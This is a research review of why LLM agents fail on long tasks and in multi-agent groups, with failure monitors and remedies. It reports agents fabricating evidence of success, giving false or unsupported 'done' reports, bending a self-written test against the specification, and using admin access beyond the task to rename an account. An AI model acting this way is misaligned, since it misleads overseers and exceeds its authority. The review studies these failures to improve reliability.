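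An agent that knew Linux better would have understood the message, so one could also call this a lack of knowledge. The 57.9% depends on many such judgements. But checking the assumption would have helped in either case. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that works out what a proposed command assumes, such as the current folder or the existence of a file, and tests it on the real system before the command runs. The tool could prevent errors like the one in the website run if it identifies the assumption that matters.

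### Whether one error decides a run

A label given in hindsight can't show whether the agent would have succeeded without the error. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs of an agent on programming tasks, restored the computer to its state after a chosen step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), and over a failed run the losses add up to the chance the agent had at the start.

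In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after it did. The agent only ran a search at that step, but the search led it to the wrong part of the code. Someone reading the transcript would not easily identify this step as the one that mattered.

The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through, which fits the early errors that Zhao and colleagues found. But only 17 of the 47 failed runs had one step that accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failures.

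Shen and colleagues also asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each run. They tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator's labels did somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of 10. Zhao's annotators chose the error that seemed to determine the outcome rather than the first mistake, so this result is a reason for caution about Zhao's labels but doesn't refute them. It seems safe to say that agents often go wrong early, but we can be much less sure which step was to blame in a particular run.

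The experiment also suggests that agents may have longer to recover than Zhao's median of one step. Shen and colleagues found that the point of no return, after which the agent almost never succeeded, came a median of six steps after the largest loss. However, they chose tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Zhao's runs may include tasks that the agent could hardly ever have solved, and for those it makes little sense to ask which error caused the failure.

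### Warnings that agents did not act on

At least one error occurred in 71% of successful runs, so errors alone don't distinguish them from failed runs. Agents in those successful runs recovered in a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps.

A visible error signal appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Zhao and colleagues report that agents in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed ones, responded to at least one signal before lock-in. The 92% must be a share of the successful runs that had a signal, because only 74% of successful runs had one.

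Part of this difference comes from how the study counts responses. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any point counts. In a failed run, a response after lock-in doesn't count, even if the first warning also came after lock-in. The run of the agent that built the website locked in at step 6, and Git's message appeared at step 23, so the agent could not have responded to it in time.

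But agents also dismiss warnings they have plainly received, as groups of agents do. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives examples from models released in 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got the result "not a number" where the documentation required a zero. It accepted the result because the older code also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a program that checks code for inconsistencies and decided that the 11 places the program flagged were acceptable.

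In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents noticed a mistake without an error message only about one time in seven. On software repair tasks, agents' own reasoning missed 76% of first mistakes, yet they still solved the task in 72% of these runs, because a failing test often exposed the problem. On terminal tasks, they noticed more of their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to less informative feedback. An operator may therefore gain more from adding a good test than from telling the agent to be careful.

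### Invented evidence of success

In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as a response to failure rather than a cause. This is plausible, but the timing is partly a result of the definitions. An agent that has begun to invent results has usually stopped trying to get real ones, so annotators will tend to place lock-in no later than the step where fabrication begins.

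Fabricated evidence can turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose that after Git's error message at step 23, the agent had reported that the website was safely in the repository and quoted an invented confirmation. The error would still be in the transcript, but an operator who read only the report would think the task was finished and the confirmation proved it. The next agent, asked to publish the website, would start from the same false belief. Before the report, the last line of the transcript was enough to show that something was wrong, but now someone would have to doubt the confirmation and check the repository. Terminal-Bench's tests do check it, but most operators have no equivalent tests for their own work.

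Coding agents can give misleading reports of their work without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work. In one session, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Because the tests really had passed, a developer who saw them would have had more reason to believe the report.

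How often agents falsely claim success seems to depend heavily on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports false claims in 45% to 48% of failures on *tau2-bench*, a customer service simulation, when only the agent could act on the system. The rate was 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could also act. Perhaps agents are less likely to claim a phone is repaired when the customer has it and can check, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

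### Detecting failure during a run

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could spot a failure while it was happening. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 beginnings from 600 runs, half of which had failed.

When the model flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time (its precision). But given only the task's name, it caught just 18.2% of the runs that had locked in (its recall). Adding the task's main requirements raised recall to only 28.8%.

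Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had broken one of them. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises, but only from 38% to 42% for outside obstacles, which usually produce visible trouble. If the monitor isn't told that the website belongs in the repository, an agent that ignores this requirement appears to be competently writing web pages.

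Most alarms also came too late to save the run. The model flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. A late alarm can still save money, because agents kept working after lock-in in 82% of failed runs. Repairing the wrong problem accounted for the largest share of these wasted steps, at 39%.

The share of alarms that are correct would fall below 82% for an agent that seldom fails. The monitor gave false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. If it checked 1,000 runs, 50 of which had locked in, it would flag about 14 of those 50 at a recall of 28.8%, and about 24 of the other 950 at a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Fewer than four in ten alarms would be correct, and a person who keeps getting false alarms may stop checking them.

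Monitors trained to predict failure do better in some settings. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure partway through a programming task and restart the agent. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. The target was to falsely flag a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping useful work from the abandoned run.

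*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many early-warning methods. It scores each method by the chance that the method ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method averaged 0.82 on programming runs, but none did better than 0.65 on customer service tasks. A monitor that works for a company's coding agents may therefore not work for its customer service agents.

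Checking a finished report against the record of the run is easier than monitoring the run as it happens. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It had the whole record and a specific claim to look for, whereas a monitor during a run has to predict what the agent will do. Given only a short request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, so the instructions matter too. This kind of check can stop a false report from reaching the next person or agent, but it can't undo what the agent did during the run.

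### What newer agents do

The main limitation of Zhao's study is the age of its models, which date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Success rates ranged from 19% to 45% across the 21 combinations. Rahman and colleagues tested a monitor using newer agents, which passed 81.8% of tasks in a later version of Terminal-Bench at the first attempt. The medians of 7, 12 and 16 steps therefore probably don't describe current agents. Zhao's study also left out runs that crashed or never finished, and it covers only command-line work.

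No newer study appears to mark the same three moments, but several have tested parts of the account. *CLI-Universe* (2026) examined failed terminal runs of four models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6. Poor checking of the result caused the largest share of each model's failures, between 47% and 60%. The agent usually made a plausible attempt and stopped without properly checking that it had worked. An AI model assigned these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

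Zeng and colleagues tested nine models from later in the year on long programming projects, in which each stage built on the agent's own earlier code. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. When an agent gave such a report, the stage had failed 57% of the time, only slightly below the 65% failure rate for all stages. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but 26% of its reports of this kind were still wrong. Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the time limit.

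The agents had often tested their work, but they based the tests on their own understanding of the task, so the tests couldn't expose a misreading. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two items in an email command to pass a test it had written, although this contradicted the official specification in its folder.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how such unnoticed errors affect later work in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 programming requests. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, depending on the model, but only 51% of the chains on average.

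Agents failed about twice as often on requests that started from code with an undetected error as on requests that started from correct code. Some of those requests were harder to begin with, so Cuadron and Gupta also had agents attempt the same requests on the original developers' code, where they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. When the starting code was correct, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it.

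Asking another model to review the work did not solve the problem. The reviewing models judged correctly whether code worked only 53% of the time. Some accepted nearly everything, while stricter ones rejected about half of the correct code. One outside message that "verification failed", followed by one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs sometimes broke other things. Naming the failed test helped more. False alarms did little damage in this experiment, since agents wrongly told to fix correct code left it working about 98% of the time. A person who tries out each new feature before asking for the next can tell the agent when one fails, without having to read any code.

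## Groups of agents that ignored the evidence of their own error

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated software company built to test agents on ordinary office work, with working chat software and AI models playing the colleagues. In one task, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

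The agent, which ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model, had an administrator's login for the chat. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner. The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed some web addresses and searched the web without success. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Turner's reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

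The task only required the agent to read the directory, but its login also let it rewrite the entries. Xu and colleagues write that the agent renamed another user. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues checked the released record of the run and found that the agent had renamed its own account.

### Tracing an error through a run

Wang and colleagues designed a form with 38 fields for tracing an error from its origin to the final failure. The table shows how the form's main questions apply to this run.

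| Question | The renamed-account run |
|---|---|
| Where did the error enter? | The agent decided to rename an account rather than search the directory |
| What carried it? | A message to the wrong colleague, then the belief that Turner had received it |
| What contradicted it? | Two Alex Turners in the directory, and Mike Chen's name above the conversation |
| Who noticed? | Nobody |
| What did anyone do about it? | Nothing |

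Tracing the cause involves judgement, even with the whole record. The agent might have written to Chen even if it had never renamed the account.

The study applied the form to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. The renamed-account run is not included because it involved a single agent. Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations. In 59 of these, the system was CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent puts together a team of experts. The other 29 used Magentic-One, in which an "orchestrator" agent directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of that system mainly with GPT-4o, so the failures come from much weaker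 models than those now available.

Claude filled in the forms, with a separate copy reading each run from start to finish. Each copy had to cite a specific step or line for every event it recorded. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. No person has independently filled in forms for the same runs, which is a serious limitation.

The Who&When runs do have human labels marking the step that people considered decisive. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 66% of the CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the Magentic-One runs. Two random guesses would fall that close together about 31% of the time in a typical CaptainAgent run, which had 9 steps, and about 9% of the time in a typical Magentic-One run, which had 33. The agreement is much better than chance, but a person and a model can agree for poor reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026)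 warns that a predictor may guess such labels from a step's position or wording alone, without comparing the step with earlier ones. The broad pattern in the results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Early errors, mostly wrong decisions

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, slightly earlier than in Zhao and colleagues' study of single coding agents. The failing output came a median of 5.5 steps after the error, and at most 126 steps after it.

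| How the error entered | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision, although the agent had adequate information | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or tool input | 26% |
| A misread or dropped observation | 11% |
| A faulty handoff between agents | 8% |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7% |
| A defective task description | 4% |
| A fault in an outside system | 1% |

In some crude fabrications, agents gave tools placeholder inputs, such as a file path called "path_to_local_copy", and the tools reported success. Fabrication was more common in CaptainAgent runs (39%) than in Magentic-One runs (7%).

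In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. An agent in such a team could follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to a wrong answer. Checking its work against those instructions would not reveal the error, because the instructions were wrong.

In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the error earlier than people had. Usually, the plan or the list of known facts already contained a false assumption, and the step that people had marked as decisive acted on it. Correcting only the marked step would have left that assumption in place for later steps to use.

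### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs. In 41 of those 60, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

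Wang and colleagues describe another published run, in which a system called HyperAgent had to fix a graphics program's slider, which stopped users from clicking on anything else. One agent wrote a test that opened a window for a person to try the slider, but no person was there. The test's only output was a message about fonts. The agent nevertheless reported that the problem "has been resolved", listed the steps of the supposed test and ended with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, said the fix had been tested and ended the task.

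The planner had the caveat but left it out of its summary of the report. Evidence is easily lost in this kind of handoff because the next agent mainly needs a conclusion to act on.

These figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study includes only failed runs. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it, and agents use the evidence to recover in 900. A study of the 100 failures would still find that agents ignored the evidence in nearly all of them. Rahman and colleagues, whose sample of single-agent runs included successes, found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake and never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

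Hindsight may also inflate the count. A reader who knows that an answer is wrong can easily pick out the one line that contradicts it, whereas the agents saw that line among many others, some of which may have been misleading. Still, the result is useful to anyone designing a check, because in most of these failures the system had already collected all the information the check would have needed.

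### New plans built on the old belief

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, tool or checking step flagged that something was wrong. The flag came from the agent that had made the error, or its orchestrator, in 17 of those runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in only 3. Agents that divided the work therefore did little to check each other. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but nobody followed it up.

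The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. This again partly reflects the study's focus on failed runs, since a run in which the agents removed the error would probably have succeeded. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the team got stuck again in a slightly different way.

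The design of Magentic-One helps explain this. Its orchestrator keeps a plan and a list of facts and guesses. After each step, it checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress. If the team stalls more than twice, the orchestrator reviews what may have gone wrong, updates the list and writes a new plan. The other agents then clear their memory of the conversation and start again.

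The orchestrator can correct a false fact at this point, but the stall shows only that the team is stuck, not which fact is false. If the false fact stays on the list, it shapes the new plan. Clearing the other agents' memories may make matters worse, because the agents lose observations that contradicted the false fact. The list is still valuable. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that kept no lists or plan, the system's performance on a set of test questions fell by 31%.

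A new plan would probably not have helped the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner either. As long as it believed that Turner had received its question, the sensible next step was to send a reminder, which would also have gone to Mike Chen. To correct the mistake, the agent had to find out that it had never asked Turner, which it could have done by checking the name above the conversation.

Replanning can work when an agent has learned something new. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed substantially more of their tasks after one round of replanning. The agents had first explored the websites, so they could base the second plan on new observations.

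Telling an agent that there is an error may not be enough to improve its work. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks in which another model had saved a wrong value. The models got 66% of the next few items right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. Most of the gain came from the item that the note named. In a separate test, a note that pointed out the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

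The researchers also rewrote the history to show the earlier agent saving the correct value, while the wrong one remained in the system. This reduced the score from 50% to 44%. Software that tidies an agent's history to save space or remove confusing mistakes could do similar harm, because the agent may see no reason to revisit a step that looks finished.

### Which remedies could have reached the errors

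For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which remedies would have detected the error and been able to act on it. It could name several per run but had to choose one as the most direct. The table shows the main remedies.

| Remedy | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
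| A task agreement fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

Nobody reran the systems with these remedies in place, so the percentages show how often a remedy could have been applied, not how often it would have worked. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, so correcting the main error might not have prevented it.

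The judge comes first because so many runs contained evidence that the agents did not use, but a judge might not recognise that evidence either. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs. The best results were 26.8% for software projects and 32.3% for command-line work. These figures understate how useful a judge could be, because it can reject a bad answer without knowing where the run went wrong. But even at the easier task of deciding whether a run had failed, each model either raised too many false alarms or missed too many real failures. If a judge recognised the problem in half of the 70 runs where it could have done so, it would catch 37% of the 95 failures.

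A judge also has to be independent of the work. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a model that successfully reviewed its own plan but then accepted its own unsupported claim to have finished. It argues that a verifier needs a fixed list of required evidence, proof from outside the model, a permanent record of failed attempts and the authority to stop the task from closing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds that the record of a run may leave out the final state of the system. Its verifier therefore runs tests and opens files itself, and reports any check it could not carry out as "not verified". Under that rule, the slider test would have counted as not verified, however confident the report sounded.

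A task agreement sets out the goal, the limits, the agent's authority and the evidence needed to show success, and it stays the same when the plan changes. Under one, the agent in the simulated company could have read the user directory but not edited it. Software would have to enforce this limit, because an instruction alone would not be enough. An agreement could also have helped the CaptainAgent teams if someone had compared the manager's version of the task with the user's original question. An agreement is less useful against a mistake within the agent's authority, such as the coffee wholesaler's misread date.

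Rechecking beliefs against the environment often takes little effort. For example, before sending a message, a harness can compare the intended recipient with the person whose conversation is open. This fails when the relevant fact is hard to observe or the system is slow to show a change.

Recording sources was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because it would stop fabrications. If a system refuses to store a claim without a source, an agent cannot simply add an invented search result to the list of facts. But an agent can still misunderstand a genuine source. The wholesaler's agent, for example, could have cited the supplier's real letter for its wrong date. There is also little evidence on how well such records work in practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of sources.

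A rule for ending stalled runs, such as alerting a person after five identical reports of waiting, would have limited the waste in the renamed-account run, but it would not have prevented the renaming or found Turner.

### Why restoring an earlier state is often not enough

Many systems save copies of an agent's state so that it can resume from an earlier point after a problem. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared data, which restoring one agent does not correct.

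A restored model may still act differently the second time, as happened when Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs. Some of the 56 runs might therefore have succeeded by luck, but an operator could not count on that.

Someone also has to know which copy to restore. If an error enters a fifth of the way through a run and becomes visible at the end, the most recent copies all contain it. Saved copies don't reveal this, which is probably why Claude listed them among the remedies that would both detect and reach the error in only one run.

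Restoring an agent's state also does not undo its effects on other systems. If someone had restored the agent in the simulated company to the moment before it renamed its account, the directory would still have shown two Alex Turners, and the agent would have had no record of creating one of them.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested how agents perform when their history disagrees with the database. They stopped agents just after a change to a database, then varied whether the history reported success and whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, a false report of success reduced the share of tasks completed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a false report of failure reduced it from 49% to 38%.

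The false report of failure also led to duplicates. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history was accurate. The false message said that no data had changed, which may have made duplicates more likely. If the row is a payment, an agent that resumes without a record of it may pay twice. Before resuming, the harness should therefore check what the agent has already done in other systems.

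The 95 runs provide little evidence about this problem, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. Agents that send emails, place orders or pay suppliers have more effects that a restore cannot undo. Restoring the agent's own state was enough in 35 of the 95 runs, and it would probably be enough even less often for these agents.

### Final answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended in the same unusual way. The orchestrator called its model to assess the team's progress, and the model provider's content filter rejected the call with an error. The orchestrator crashed, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

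A text search of all 184 runs in Who&When found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness supplied the final answer. This result is among the most reliable in the study because it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

The people who labelled Who&When blamed the orchestrator in only 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21. Some of these labels may be partly right, since the browsing agent could have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the crash meant that the mistake could not be corrected, and the labels don't record the crash. Researchers use Who&When to test methods for finding the agent responsible for a failure. On these runs, a method can score well by blaming the browsing agent for an answer that came from the harness.

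An operator who received only the final answer would have had the same difficulty, because the harness turned the crash's error message into what looked like a normal result. A better model or a more careful team of agents would not have prevented this. The harness should have reported the crash and left the answer blank.

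## Errors planted in groups of agents

All 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced had failed, so they cannot show how often a group of agents gets the right answer despite an error. An experimenter can measure this by planting a known error in a run and comparing it with an otherwise identical run without the error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using groups of agents that answered questions. An error given to one agent usually did little damage, but the same error given to all of them did a lot.

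### The same run with and without the error

Most of the experiments used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An AI model planted the error with a small edit that kept the text fluent, such as changing a name, date or quantity. The researchers ran the same agents on the same question twice, once with the original text and once with the altered text. They then compared each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs.

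Suppose the original text gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the altered text gives it as 1923. If the first agent writes 1932 in both runs, it has stopped the error. If it writes 1923 in the altered run, the error reaches the next agent, which may still correct it. The final answer could be right in either case, so finding out which agent stopped the error requires comparing each agent's output across the two runs.

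An AI model gave each difference a score from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. The study covered six arrangements of agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was one of three versions of Qwen.

| Arrangement | How the agents work together |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Each agent passes its result to the next |
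| Parallel vote | Agents answer separately and the most common answer wins |
| Debate | Agents read one another's answers and revise their own |
| Hierarchy | A lead agent combines the work of the others |
| Feedback | Later agents send comments back for a fixed number of rounds |
| Mesh | Agents exchange results with several others |

### How an error shrinks or grows

Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, uses two equations for each agent. The first, x_in = A f, describes how differences reach the agent. The term f lists the differences in everything that feeds into the agent, such as other agents' outputs and the altered text, and A is how much of each ends up in its input. The second, x_out = M x_in, describes how the agent responds, where M is how much of the input difference appears in its output.

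With four kinds of error, x_in and x_out are lists of four numbers, and A and M are matrices. The matrices can represent cases where a false fact in the input leads to invented content in the output. REPA estimates A and M for each agent from pairs of runs, then applies them in the order in which the agents work. It treats each round of feedback as a new step.

In a made-up example, three agents work in a row, and each receives exactly what the previous one produced, so A is 1. There is a single measure of error, so M is an ordinary number. The altered text differs from the original by 0.5.

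| Agent | Difference received | Response (M) | Difference passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Checker | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Writer | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

An agent reduces the error if its response is below 1 and amplifies it if its response is above 1. The checker might remove half of the false claims (a response of 0.5), while the writer might draw new conclusions from those that remain (1.2). The whole chain multiplies the difference by 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.48.

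The damage also depends on where the error enters. If someone alters only the text that the writer receives, the difference grows from 0.50 to 0.60 because the checker never sees it. If the writer reads both the altered source and the checker's report, the difference in its input could be as high as 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, which it increases to 0.84. Most of that error reaches the writer without passing through the checker, which works as well as before.

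REPA can only approximate the effect of a vote, because it assumes that doubling the difference in an agent's input doubles the difference in its output. When one of three voters is wrong, the result stays the same, but when two make the same mistake, it changes completely.

### One misled agent or a misled group

When only one agent received the planted error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average across the six arrangements, depending on the model. When every agent that read the shared text received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its groups still lost between 21 and 33 points when every agent that read the shared text got the altered version.

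The effect also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, shared exposure reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback arrangement. Someone who compared the two without planting errors would probably have chosen the mesh. An agent in a mesh may receive the same false date from several other agents as well as from the source, which could look like confirmation, but the study did not test this explanation.

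The other agents may have kept the loss from a single agent's exposure small without detecting the error. They still had the correct text, so they could have produced the right answer themselves and outvoted or overwritten the wrong one. When every agent reads the altered text, none has the correct version unless the model can supply the fact without the text.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested a different kind of planted error by making agents themselves faulty. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups and 23.7 in sequences. The paper attributes the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. In a sequence, the next agent usually has only one version and nothing to compare it with. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are older models, so the ranking of the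 three structures is probably more useful than the exact losses.

A hierarchy would help the coffee wholesaler less if all its agents ran on the same model and misread the date in the same way. The shared misreading would have the same effect as a false source they all relied on.

### Predicting which errors will spread

Yu and colleagues tested whether REPA could rank combinations of planted error and arrangement by how far the error would spread. On new questions, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84 across the three models, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final difference from the initial one without following the error through each agent, averaged 0.47.

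This comparison probably overstates REPA's advantage. For each arrangement, the regression used the same formula for errors given to one agent and errors given to all, although the two have very different effects. REPA also had information about where the error entered, which may explain part of its advantage. The AI model that scored the differences also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

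REPA was much better at ranking errors than at predicting the size of their effects. Its predictions were off by about 0.23 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, it ranked errors well for DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but its predictions were off by an average of 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. An operator could use such a method to decide which agent needs attention, but not to calculate how much damage to expect.

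The researchers also used REPA to choose one agent to receive additional evidence from a search of relevant documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points, and token use rose by 16%. But these runs contained no planted errors, so the gain shows that evidence helps the agents answer questions, not that it repairs a known error. Some of the gain would presumably have occurred whichever agent received the evidence.

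The choice of agent seems to have mattered. Giving the evidence to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and was less accurate with all three models than giving it to the agent REPA chose. REPA's targeting used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the evidence to every agent. It was 4 points more accurate than that approach with one model, 2 points less accurate with another and further behind with the third. The study did not include a randomly chosen agent given the same evidence for comparison, which would have been the clearest test of REPA's choice.

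In ordinary work, nobody has a second run without the error to compare with. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single completed run to estimate how likely each agent's answer is to be wrong. The method first gives the receiving agent a score, b, based on signs of uncertainty in that agent's answer. It then uses the exchange with the sender to estimate two effects on the receiver's risk: δ₀ if the sender was right and δ₁ if the sender was wrong.

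If r is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong, the method adds (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁ to b and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Suppose δ₀ = −1, δ₁ = 2 and b = 0, which alone would give a 50% risk. A 20% chance that the sender was wrong gives a total of −0.4 and a risk of about 40% for the receiver, while a 60% chance gives a total of 0.8 and a risk of about 69%. The method repeats this for the next agent, so risk can build up along a sequence. However, δ₁ can be negative, for instance when the exchange suggests that the receiver noticed the mistake and corrected it.

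Ganguly and colleagues measured how often the method gave a randomly chosen wrong final answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. On average, it scored about 0.05 higher than an earlier method that also tracked inherited risk. When agents worked in sequence, the score was 0.655 with risk carried forward from all the earlier agents, and 0.631 with only the previous agent's own uncertainty. Across mathematics and medical questions, scores ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.89.

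The tests used very small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also needs the receiving agent's answer, so it can't stop that agent from using a false message. It could still help an operator choose which final answers a person should check before anyone acts on them.

### Longer chains

In the made-up chain, the checker halved the error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in real chains by following individual claims from one agent's answer to the next. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two agents and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three.

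Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, 35% became correct, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed wrong and 7% got worse. Agents deleted another 11% and introduced errors into about 4% that had been correct. In chains of three agents, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent can reduce unsupported claims by removing detail, including true detail.

The apparent improvement along the chain may also come partly from the choice of models. Each model's reported average matches the average for its position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The last agent may therefore have made fewer unsupported claims because it was a different model, not because it corrected the others.

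A further test with different orders suggests that both explanations are partly right. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, where lower is better. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first, so the earlier answers seem to have helped. Chains that ended with Llama 3 did better still, at about 0.27. The researchers also planned a test with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results for either, so it is unclear whether the improvement would continue in longer chains.

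### With and without a coordinator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested groups of agents on tasks that require tools, including web research, financial analysis, office work and software repair. They compared 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task. They did not plant errors, but they found that groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while groups with a coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

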